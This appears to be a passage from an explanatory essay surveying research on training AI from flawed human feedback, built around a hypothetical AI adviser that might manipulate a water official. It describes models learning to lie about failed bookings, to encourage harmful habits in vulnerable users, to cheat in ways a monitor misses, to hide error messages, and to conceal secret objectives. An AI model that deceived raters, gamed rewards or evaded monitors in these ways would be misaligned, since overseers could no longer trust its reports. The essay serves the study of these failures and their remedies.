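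In one study, researchers took a small chat model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the users asked for help booking a ticket, and the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when told about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users discussed their problems as if with a therapist, and some rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

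At first, all the simulated users in the therapy setting gave feedback like this, which isn't realistic. Williams and colleagues therefore had as few as 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest gave sensible feedback. The background information about those 2% hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the harmful habit in these users and to give everybody else appropriate advice. It still did so when the background information didn't describe the users as gullible.

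In this experiment, the ratings missed manipulation of one kind of user. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the other 98% would have objected to being manipulated, but their objections taught the model only how to treat people like them. The average rating across all users would have looked excellent, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

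Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem and were surprised by how little worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to fix the problem, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. They also had another language model screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which was harder for the screening model to detect.

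The users were simulated, and the researchers chose feedback that they expected to cause trouble. They admit that one of their four settings, in which users ask whether to try something risky, was unrealistic. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how common this is among real users. It does show that an agent can learn to target even a small group of vulnerable users, as long as something in the conversation reveals who they are.

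Paid raters are harder to manipulate. A model usually knows nothing about who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The water adviser, however, writes for one official and may well have her past decisions and ratings on file, so it could also learn her particular weaknesses.

### How well people keep track of their own choices

The official can more easily mark down manipulation if she can tell when something other than her own judgment has decided for her. Psychologists have studied a failure to notice this, called choice blindness. They ask someone to choose between two faces, secretly switch the pictures, and then ask the person to explain the choice. Most people don't notice the switch and give reasons for picking the face they had turned down.

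*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choices are switched, using the kind of ratings that train AI systems. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better answer in 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 people missed all four of theirs. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

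The 91% figure probably overstates somewhat how often people missed a switch, because it counts a switch as detected only if the person said so at the time. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of what was happening. Nine objected to none of the switches but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, and some justifications matched the original choice rather than the text on the page. So some people probably noticed something and didn't mention it. But the ratings used in training would be the same as if they had noticed nothing.

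Wu switched the answers after people had chosen, whereas a manipulative adviser influences the choice itself, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how often people fail to notice manipulation. The participants also had no stake in the texts. Wu notes that people in an earlier study detected a third to a half of the switches when the subject was their own moral or political attitudes, and an official might be similarly attentive about her own city's water. The experiment is better evidence against relying on raters' stated reasons as a safeguard. If the drought report swayed the official, she could probably give a sincere and sensible explanation that didn't mention the drought.

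Wu also tested how wrong training labels affect a reward model by randomly swapping preferred and rejected answers. With 10% of the labels swapped, the usual measure of accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the model reversed its ranking of about 11% of pairs. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped in a small model and 33% in a larger one. The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Swapping the 30% of pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the clearest winner left most of it intact.

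In the extreme case, half the labels are wrong and they contain no information. Wu used a reward model trained on such labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers. Its picks were no better than random, but the scores it gave them rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from. Developers who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. These labeling errors were random, so they weakened the signal without favoring any particular kind of answer. But a reward model that has learned officials' consistent preference for arranged evidence will look more accurate, because it predicts their ratings better.

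### Penalising the cheating that gets caught

In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or get credit for in several dishonest ways (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*). To test what happens when a monitor misses some cheating, they designed one that always caught one kind and never caught the others. Before this training, the model cheated about 5% of the time. When trained without a monitor, it learned to cheat on most puzzles, in the way the monitor would have caught.

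They then penalised whatever the monitor flagged. The model stopped the detectable cheating completely and instead cheated undetectably on about 26% of the puzzles. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, as the annex example would suggest. Anyone relying on the monitor would have seen a cheating rate of zero and might have concluded that the model was honest.

The same thing happened with a much smaller model in six simpler environments. Penalising flagged answers, or leaving them out of training, removed nearly all the detectable cheating but left a high rate of undetectable cheating. Ward, Hu and colleagues chose environments and monitors where they expected penalties to backfire, so we can't infer from their results how often this happens elsewhere.

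One remedy, gradient routing, uses the monitor's flags to control where in the model a lesson is stored, without letting them affect the reward. It adds two sets of new parameters to the model. When the monitor flags an answer, training adjusts only the first set, and adjusts it twice as strongly. Otherwise, training adjusts both. The model is also trained on a different programming task with the first set switched off, so that it works properly without that set. Deleting the first set at the end also removes the cheating, if all goes well. The method is named after the gradient, the calculation that determines how training adjusts each parameter.

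On the arithmetic puzzles, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts before the parameters were deleted and on almost none afterwards. In a version where cheating was impossible, its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The routing contributed to the drop in cheating, since the model still cheated about 22% of the time when parameters were added and deleted in the same way but without regard to the monitor.

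Part of the explanation is that the model never had a reason to change how it cheated. A penalty discourages detectable cheating, and the model then happens upon another way to cheat that works. Without the penalty, the model kept cheating detectably, and undetectable cheating never became established. This can't be the full explanation, because in some of the simpler environments the model cheated undetectably throughout training, and deleting the parameters still removed most of that cheating. Ward, Hu and colleagues suggest that learning to cheat in one way may make other cheating depend on the same parameters, but they describe their evidence for this as weak.

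A model trained with this method sometimes performed worse at its real task than one trained with penalties, and in one environment it cheated so consistently during training that it had no honest answers to learn from. When only half the puzzles allowed cheating, a simpler method worked just as well. The researchers gave the model instructions that invited it to cheat during training, then removed them afterwards. They tested only monitors with simple, fixed blind spots, and the AI judges that developers are more likely to use could behave differently.

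For the water adviser, routing would mean continuing to reward flattery during training, so that the adviser has no reason to look for something subtler, and then deleting the parameters that learned to flatter before putting the adviser to work. But this official dislikes flattery, and her low ratings penalize it. The developers would have to replace her ratings of the flagged reports with the ones she would have given if the flattery had worked. Even then, deleting those parameters would stop the adviser from burying information in an annex only if it had come to rely on them for that too. Two ways of cheating on a puzzle are quite similar, but it is less clear that telling someone she has rare vision has much in common with choosing what goes in an annex.

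## What has been proved about learning from feedback with gaps

A proof can cover a whole class of training methods if its assumptions hold, whereas an experiment tests particular models on particular ratings. Researchers have proved several results about learning from feedback that is missing or wrong in places. They wrote about honesty or about reward in general and hardly mentioned manipulation, but the water official's ratings have gaps of the same kind.

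### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined developers who train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then search for a sequence of actions that leads to footage they like. Some sequences would produce such footage by tampering with the cameras. The model "knows" about the tampering, in the sense that its predictions take account of it, but the developers see only the footage. Christiano and colleagues asked how to train the model to report what it knows about events off screen. They called this problem eliciting latent (hidden) knowledge, or ELK.

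ARC, the research group behind the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. A model that answers questions well may have learned this mapping, or it may have learned to predict what a person watching the footage would believe and give that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call the second kind of model a human simulator. It follows what Christiano had earlier called the instrumental policy, and it will report that all is well whenever the footage looks good.

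### Correct feedback without honesty

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem. Their main example is an AI weather reporter that answers questions about the weather. The AI and its developers see the same report, which gives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the other measurements, so the AI may be able to guess it well. The developers can reward correct answers about temperature, but they can't check answers about sunshine.

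Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest decision that is wrong. So will a referee who has excellent linesmen but overrules them because he wrongly thinks they take bribes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for an agent that has enough information to settle the question and a good enough model of the world. Rewarding such an agent for being right also rewards it for being honest. Developers may therefore be tempted to train it on questions they can check and hope that it will also be honest on the rest.

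But an evaluation simulator, an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, does equally well in training. "Evaluator" here means any checking mechanism, human or not. Suppose the wind gauge jams after training, and the AI learns of this but the developers don't. Suppose also that the developers assume every warm, dry day is sunny, while the AI has learned to recognise the overcast ones.

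| Question | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature, in training | 12°C | 12°C |
| Wind, once the gauge has jammed at zero | Windy, judging by the season and the other readings | No wind |
| Sunshine, on a warm, dry, overcast day | Overcast | Sunny |

The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in any training situation but would make some elsewhere. If a training method could produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, it could produce the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove this by defining two goals, one that rewards the most probable answer and one that rewards matching the evaluator's answer. While the evaluator is always right, the same behaviour achieves both goals, so agents with different goals can't be distinguished by their scores. The first time the evaluator is wrong, the two agents give different answers. Demski's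 bridge-building example relied on the same idea.

Additional correct feedback doesn't help unless it covers every situation in which the evaluator would be wrong. Economists have ways to encourage honesty, such as scoring rules that reward forecasters most when they report what they really believe. Friedl and colleagues point out that these rules require someone to learn the true outcome. The rules also depend on rewarding the forecaster each time, whereas developers want an AI system to stay honest after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded.

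Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem also assumes that the method is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly in training. They define this to mean that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Real training methods probably do favour some of these agents over others, perhaps because some are easier to learn. But the theorem still applies unless developers know that their method favours the honest ones, which they can't learn from the ratings. Friedl and colleagues suggest trying feedback based on a model's internal workings, which the theorem doesn't cover.

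They also prove that if evaluators make predictable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible training score is an evaluation simulator. The proof uses Christiano's earlier point that a false answer scores higher than the true one wherever people are reliably wrong. Unpredictable mistakes needn't have this effect, because the truth may still be the best guess about what the evaluator will say.

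Still, the result applies only to agents that score as highly as possible, and Cundy and Gleave's honest models did not. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide up the world in the same way, so that every question has a clear meaning for both. This leaves out the difficulty of translating between the agent's concepts and the developers', which ARC considered central, so ELK could be harder than Friedl and colleagues' model of it.

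### When some of the rewards are false

Friedl and colleagues consider agents that have already learned to score well. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn the true rewards when some of the rewards it observes are false. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. In another, based on a real experiment, an AI playing a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

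In their model, each situation has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only the observed one. They measure the learner's performance by regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true rewards. Their first theorem is that if the observed rewards could be false in any way at all, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

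The proof pairs each possible world with its mirror image. In a simplified version of the robot's choice, the sensor reads 1 while the robot showers and 0 while it bakes cakes. Both readings are right in the first world and wrong in its mirror image, where baking is worth 1 a minute and showering 0. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends 90 minutes showering and 10 baking, it earns 90 in the first world and 10 in the second. However it divides its 100 minutes, the two totals add up to 100, so it can't be sure of earning more than 50.

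The official's ratings also fit two explanations equally well. The official may want a fair account and sometimes miss manipulation, or may enjoy being steered as long as it's done gracefully. We reject the second explanation because of what we know about people. The ratings don't rule it out, so an adviser would need to get that knowledge from another source to reject it.

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier. They limited the number of situations with false rewards, made good situations plentiful, and let the agent reach any situation and stay there. An agent that pursues observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible, and so can one that pursues only true reward and treats observed reward as evidence of it. With ten risky situations, of which at most two have false rewards, either agent can end up earning 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1. This happens because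 the agent has to settle on whichever situation looks best given the evidence, and there is always another possible world, with the same observed rewards, where that situation is the worst.

This matters for Christiano's hope that an agent will aim at what its overseer would want on reflection. An adviser could sincerely seek the official's informed approval and treat her ratings only as evidence of it, but still write the drought report because the ratings are misleading.

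#### Checking from somewhere else

The robot learns about the shower only from inside it, where its sensor is broken. If it could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth, the broken sensor wouldn't matter. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of learning decoupled and prove that it can recover the true rewards.

Suppose an agent can be in situation A or B, each worth a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is an unreliable place to observe from. If the agent sees a reward of 0 for A while in A, and 1 for B while in B, either reading could be false, so three possibilities remain: the readings are right, both situations are worth 0, or both are worth 1. If it instead sees both rewards from both situations, and each time sees 0 for A and 1 for B, the readings must be right, because they could be wrong only if both situations were unreliable.

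If at most q places are unreliable, the agent can use a majority vote to learn the true reward of any situation it can observe from more than 2q places. With two unreliable places, it needs five, because at least three will be right and agree with each other. One observation is enough if it comes from a place the agent knows to be reliable, such as a laboratory where people carefully evaluate situations the agent has been in elsewhere. Stories could also help, since they describe the value of situations far from where the agent hears them. Watching what a person does is less useful, because it mostly reveals the value of whatever that person could do next.

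For the official, the equivalent is to have the report judged by someone it hasn't influenced, such as a colleague who already knows the history of overruns. But Everitt and colleagues proved their result for errors that depend on where the observer is, like the robot's broken sensor, and they note that people's errors of judgement probably need a different analysis. Several judges help most when they make different errors. If a monthly price feels smaller than a lump sum to nearly everyone, then nearly every reader is unreliable in the same way, and a vote among a hundred officials will confirm the mistake.

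#### Optimising less hard

Everitt and colleagues also studied what to do when no outside check is available. A quantilising agent picks at random from all the options whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of taking the one with the highest observed reward. If false rewards are rare and good options plentiful, it will usually pick a good one. They show that when at most 0.1% of situations have false rewards, the agent's long-run regret can be kept to about 0.06 per step, given their assumptions about how common good situations are and how freely the agent can move.

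One experiment tested quantilising agents, which choose at random among highly rated options, in a small grid with four good squares, each worth 0.9, and one false square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning algorithm spent nearly all its time on the false square and earned about 0.009 per step. One quantilising agent averaged about 0.77, though results varied widely between runs. With only one good square, none of the versions tested averaged more than 0.38. A quantilising adviser would therefore help if few of the reports the official rates highly were manipulative. In many areas such reports may be common, since a writer can arrange evidence in many ways and only a few of them are fair.

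### Raters who see only part of what happens

Everitt and colleagues let rewards be false for any reason. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied the case where rewards are false because the rater can't see everything the agent does. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to research a question online sees the answer but not the web pages, and may still click thumbs-up. In their model, the rater sees some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates according to how good she expects the whole to be. Given unlimited ratings, ordinary training then favours the behaviour that looks best to her.

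Lang and colleagues prove that this leads to two kinds of error. In deceptive inflation, the agent gets better ratings by making the rater overestimate it more. In overjustification, the agent does worse work in order to stop the rater from underestimating it. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. A student who spends the whole hour proving how much work got done leaves the adviser better informed but makes worse use of the meeting.

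The theorem says that if the behaviour that looks best isn't really the best, it must involve at least one of these errors. We can see why from a piece of bookkeeping:

how good it looks = how good it is + overestimate − underestimate.

When the behaviour that looks best to the rater is worse than the best behaviour, the rater must either overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification. In the invented scores for the water reports, the drought report looks like a 9 but is a 2, while the plain report looks like a 7 and is a 7. The drought report is therefore deceptive inflation, with an overestimate of 7. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and it sets no bounds on the size of the errors.

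#### How suspicious the rater should be

In the main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only the log. Installing both is worth 11 points in total, stopping after the drivers is worth 1, and trying and failing to install CUDA is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. The rater would deduct another r points for this if she knew about it.

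Suppose she sees a log that mentions only the drivers and thinks there is a probability h that it hides a failure. The log is then worth 1 − h(5 + r) to her, while a log with a visible error is worth −4. Hiding errors therefore gets better ratings whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r).

If r is 1, the agent stops hiding failures only if she is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides one. If r is 5, the threshold is 50%. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on ratings from a simulated human, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts.

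Assuming the worst can also lead raters to reward the wrong behavior. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. Attempting it is worth −2.5 on average (0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 4), so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect its 1 point. But if r is 1 and the rater is 90% sure that silence hides a failure, she will value stopping at −4.4. The agent then gets better ratings by attempting an installation that will probably fail and showing her the errors.

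### Working out what the rater believed

Everitt and colleagues note that if we knew exactly how observed rewards related to true ones, we could correct for the errors. Lang and colleagues examined how much this helps when we know the rater's beliefs. If the rater gives a silent log a good rating because she thinks the agent didn't attempt the installation, we should count her rating as approval of not attempting it rather than approval of hiding a failure.

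An agent that models the rater's beliefs correctly can sometimes use her ratings to work out exactly what she wants, but not always. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to suppress errors. Suppose the rater thinks both equally likely and values the log at 11. Her rating fits someone who values success at 11 either way, but it also fits someone who values it at 1 without error suppression and 21 with it. More ratings can't distinguish these two people, because they would rate every log identically. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. They prove that, apart from a constant added to every value, it consists of exactly those differences in value that cancel out when averaged according to the rater's beliefs. An agent that guesses wrong about these differences might hide errors even if it models the rater's beliefs perfectly.

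In a second example, where the agent can produce long logs that the rater would rather not read, they show that no ambiguity remains. Across both examples, they tried four settings in which ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour. Taking the rater's beliefs into account fixed three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because the theory predicted some ambiguity there. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about what she values. This matters because nobody could describe a real person's beliefs exactly.

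#### One noticed case

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes the rater as thinking in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple, is valid or contains a security hole, because people don't form beliefs about every step an agent might have taken. For each feature, the model multiplies how much of it she believes is present by how much she likes it, and her rating is the total. In the paper's examples, the rater sees everything but misjudges some of it, which is closer to the official's position than a missing log is.

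In one of these examples, a rater looks at four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Since she never believes she is looking at a hole, her ratings contain no information about how she feels about holes, and a system could conclude that she likes them. Lang and Forré then add one piece of code in which she does notice a hole. Her rating of that piece shows how she feels about holes, so the system can correct her rating of the piece where she missed one.

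In the water adviser example, suppose the official gives a 7 to a report that buries the overruns in an annex, because she never opens the annex. That rating alone doesn't show how she would judge the burying. She then opens the annex of an otherwise identical report, sees what the adviser has done, and gives it a 2. A system that knew what she had believed each time could work out that she deducts five points for burying the overruns, and change the first rating to a 2 as well. Under ordinary training, the official had to catch more than a quarter of the manipulative reports before honesty became the better strategy. With knowledge of her beliefs, one rating made without opening the annex and one made after opening it could be enough.

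That is a big improvement, but it requires the system to know which reports bury something and which of those the official saw through. We were already fairly confident that she would object to manipulation if she knew about it. The hard part was telling when she had been manipulated without noticing, and Lang and Forré's theorem assumes the system already knows this.

Lang and Forré suggest that the system's model of the rater needn't be exact, as long as it can represent everything that the true model can. Developers might build such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which seem to contain many of the features that people think in. A richer model can leave more ambiguity than the true one about what the rater wants, and never leaves less, so developers might need ratings of a wider variety of cases. Lang and Forré describe the proposal as preliminary and hope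 that others will test it.

The choice of features also affects how much the system can learn from one noticed case. If "flattery" and "burying things in an annex" are separate features, the system learns nothing about the annex when she catches the adviser flattering her. If both count as "leaving me with a false impression", catching one might be enough for the system to learn about both. Christiano's argument assumes something like the broader feature, since it relies on the agent recognising that an overseer who objects to one kind of manipulation would object to the others.

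### From honesty to manipulation

An agent that solved ELK could still write the drought report. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as honest if it gives its best guess whenever someone asks it about a fact. The adviser could meet this definition when asked about the cost, the yield and the overruns, and still choose what to put on the first page.

Honest answers would still be very useful against manipulation. The developers could attach the same question to every report: "Would the official object to this if she understood its effect on her?" The answer is yes or no, which leaves less room for the partial truths that worried Armstrong, and the official wouldn't need to suspect anything to ask it. Whether she would approve if informed would then be one more latent fact for the adviser to report. But the developers can't check the answer in the cases that matter most, so they couldn't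 be certain an adviser trained on the cases they can check would answer honestly in the others.

The impossibility proof also applies directly to manipulation. Friedl and colleagues derive it from a more general result about any two goals that require the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards. "Don't manipulate the official" and "don't let her catch you" are two such goals if she notices all the manipulation in training but would miss some later. If she predictably misses some kinds of manipulation in training and rates them above honest reports, the best-scoring adviser manipulates her.

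The proofs are too optimistic about manipulation in that they don't cover agents whose reports influence the overseer's judgement. Friedl and colleagues' evaluator decides on the right answer independently of what the agent tells her. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out agents that report on their own work, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and assures her that they are growing. Everitt and colleagues list as an open question what happens when the agent's actions can change which rewards are false. The official's mistakes aren't fixed in advance, because the water adviser can cause new ones through the report she is judging.

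### "Not guaranteed" and "unlikely"

None of these results shows how likely a trained agent is to be dishonest or manipulative. Friedl and colleagues' theorem would hold whether a training method produced honest agents 99 times out of 100 or once in 100. Their argument also applies to a program that learns addition from examples. However many correct examples it is trained on, some rule fits them all but gives the wrong answer to a sum outside the training set. Programs still learn to add, because training doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit.

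In ELK, the ratings give the AI no reason to prefer reporting the truth to reporting what its questioner believes, so the popular blog Astral Codex Ten says it might as well flip a coin. But ratings are only one influence on what a model learns. A language model has already read a huge amount of text before anyone rates its answers, and it may find one of the two policies much easier to learn. To find out which, researchers have to train models in settings where they can check the answers, then test them on questions for which the training gave no feedback.

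## Whether honesty trained where it can be checked carries over

Christiano proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. A language model has learned to predict text in both English and French but has seen very few translations. Its developers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They reward it for correct answers about grammar, which they can check in a textbook, and about vocabulary, which they can check in a dictionary. They cannot check its answers about tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. Christiano wanted to know whether its answers about tone would reflect what it had learned.

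An experimenter can find out what the developers can't by asking bilingual people whose judgements of tone played no part in the training. Tone might be harder than grammar, so Christiano suggested comparing two models on the same category, one that had received feedback on it and one that hadn't. The model here already uses its knowledge of tone for something else, so a bad answer suggests that training never taught it to report that knowledge, rather than that it doesn't understand French.

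Machine learning systems usually generalise best from thousands of varied examples, but Christiano was interested in experiments with only three to five categories. He thought the real problem would involve a few large jumps in difficulty. Some questions people can answer quickly, some need careful thought, some can be answered correctly only after very thorough analysis, and some people never get right. The water official faces similar jumps. She spots flattery immediately, she could spot the mismatched prices if she checked the units, and an auditor with a week would find the overruns. There may also be ways of framing a report that no human reader would notice.

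### Ruling out bad answers without knowing the good one

Christiano guessed that training a model on grammar and vocabulary wouldn't be enough to get honest answers about tone. He thought it much more likely to work if the developers also rewarded answers about tone for being plausible. They don't know whether the speaker is sad, but they know what an answer should look like. If they ask whether the speaker is angry or sad, the reply that *en colère* means "angry" answers the wrong question, while the reply that the word *fin* suggests sadness is at least the right kind of answer. They could add stricter checks, such as asking about the same phrase in several contexts and comparing the answers. A model that passes them all either tells the truth or makes things up very convincingly. Since it already has to tell the truth about grammar and vocabulary, telling the truth about tone might be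 easier to learn than making things up.

One commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%, arguing that researchers who reward plausible answers tend to get plausible answers, which may or may not be correct. The commenter also thought the checks would allow too wide a range of models, from completely honest ones to ones that are coherent but often wrong. Christiano replied that coherence is demanding, because a model has to understand what words mean to people to keep its answers consistent. He argued that each further check rules out more of the bad ways to answer, so the outcome depends on whether honesty is the easiest way that remains. He put the chance of a strong positive result at roughly 50%. Their standards differed slightly, since the commenter would have counted a model that was honest most of the time as a failure.

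Like follow-up questions, these checks would miss the drought report, because its true statements don't contradict each other. A check that could catch it would have to compare the report's emphasis with what matters for the decision, which somebody would first have to work out.

Christiano's biggest worry was that the experiment might be too easy. Text from the internet includes plenty of honest answers about French and very little convincing nonsense about it, so a language model may have an advantage that it won't have on questions no human can answer. He suggested also trying the experiment on a program that plays a game such as Go and has to explain board positions in English.

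### Learning from a supervisor that makes mistakes

In the best-known early experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023), Burns and colleagues used a weak AI model to stand in for the human overseer. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels that were often wrong, produced by a model about as capable as GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 still did better than the weak model, and it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training also encouraged it to keep confident answers that disagreed with the labels.

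The feedback in this experiment was wrong in exactly the cases that mattered, which makes it more relevant to the water official than an experiment with missing feedback. But the method worked much worse for reward models, where ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also warned that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than GPT-2's, because language models are trained on so much human writing.

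### From admitting errors to admitting secret objectives

More recent experiments have tried to teach honesty directly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and turned them into 770 short conversations in which a model answers a question and a user then asks whether the answer was true. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on both the answers and the replies to the follow-up question, so it learned to give false answers half the time and always admit afterwards when an answer was false.

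They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective in its instructions, and told it to keep the objective strictly confidential. It might have to plan a conference but book every flight with American Airlines, however expensive, or organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and hardly ever confessed when it had none. Its F1 score, which is 1 only if questioning catches every secret objective and raises no false alarms, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference.

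Li and colleagues changed the training data to find out why this worked, and two of the changes nearly eliminated the effect. In one, the wrong answers were already in the conversation and the model learned only to admit them. Detection then fell sharply in two tasks, and questioning recovered no details in any task. GPT-4.1 already admitted such errors almost perfectly, so this training had little to correct. The original training had also taught it to give false answers, which made it less reliable at admitting them and left more for the training in admission to correct.

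The other change used very hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually in the same way. When Li and colleagues trained it to call those answers false, the wider honesty mostly disappeared. When they trained it to stand by the wrong answers it believed, much of the honesty came back. So the wider honesty depended more on whether an admission matched the model's belief than on whether it matched the facts. This makes the overseer's job harder, because facts can be looked up but it isn't easy to find out what a model believes. If the official rewards the adviser for confessing to errors that it doesn't think it made, she may teach it to say whatever she wants to hear.

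Li and colleagues chose secret objectives that another AI model rarely noticed from the record of the task. But each objective was written in the trained model's instructions, so an overseer who could read those would have found it without this honesty training. An objective that a model had picked up in training would be harder to find, and the model might not be able to describe it. After the honesty training, the model also followed its developers' instructions less often when they conflicted with a user's (61% of the time, down from 72%), so some of its candour about secret objectives may have been disobedience. It denied having a secret objective more often when the questioning began with an open question instead of a multiple-choice one.

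### Whether there was dishonesty to correct

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after its main answer on whether it had followed its instructions. Another model scored the report for accuracy. This score didn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model lost nothing by confessing. When tested on kinds of misbehaviour that differed from those it was trained on, it confessed somewhat more often than it had before the training.

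It is hard to tell whether the model became more honest. The original model already confessed fairly well, and when the researchers examined the confessions that had missed something, they found no deliberate omissions before or after training, so the improvement could have come from more thorough reports. In a more revealing experiment, the model learned to fool a weak grader about how many words it had put in each line. The grader's judgements got worse as the model learned this, but the model's confessions became almost completely reliable. This is close to the official's situation, since the reward for the main answer had a blind spot. But the researchers didn't run the same experiment without confession training, so they can't say how much of the honesty came from that training.

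In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether training makes models more honest, using five settings in which models say things they believe to be false. In three of these settings, the models had been deliberately trained to lie. Training on admissions unrelated to those lies raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and training on general examples of honesty raised it to 65%. Giving models a separate place to write, where they would be rewarded only for honesty, did no better than making them more honest in general.

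A rise from 27% to 65% is substantial evidence that honesty can spread to topics the training didn't cover, although the models still lied about a third of the time. The result depends on the models having lied to begin with, meaning that they said things they believed were false. A water adviser trained to say that the old mains are sound may still believe they leak, or it may have come to believe what it says. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) shows that many models trained to lie fail this test, because nobody has verified that they believe the opposite of what they say. In those cases, "more honest" may only mean that later training made the model less likely to repeat a false statement.

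### Faults that an outside reader would miss

Most of these experiments tested new cases, but an attentive overseer might still have caught some of them. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used faults that are much harder to recognise. The test model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and never to admit it. One supposed bias favoured answers that gave a country's population in brackets, even when it was irrelevant. A reader who hadn't heard of these biases would see an odd detail but have little reason to suspect anything.

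Dietz and colleagues added a small set of parameters to the model and switched them on only after it had answered, so that it would review its own answer. To train it to do this, they had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write instructions that would cause misbehaviour, such as flattering a student about an essay. Claude then reviewed the resulting answer. Because it knew the instructions, it could identify faults that the answer alone would not reveal.

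The reviewer caught about 96% of the answers that exploited an invented bias and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the others. It did equally well when the researchers left out every training example about flattery or cheating for reward. An ordinary copy of Llama that read the same answers flagged 46% of the bad ones, so an outside reader of similar ability missed more than half, though a more capable reader might have found more. The researchers trained each version only once and reported the best result from several ways of asking for the review.

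*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, published in November 2026, describes a method that doesn't need examples of misconduct. It adds an "observer" to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the model's parameters but answers questions about the model in the third person. In training, it predicts what the model is about to say, or works out from one of the model's answers what hidden instruction the model was following, such as to talk like a pirate. The researchers can check the observer's answers against what the model does, so nobody has to judge whether they are honest.

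The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of problem it had not trained on. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Training on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
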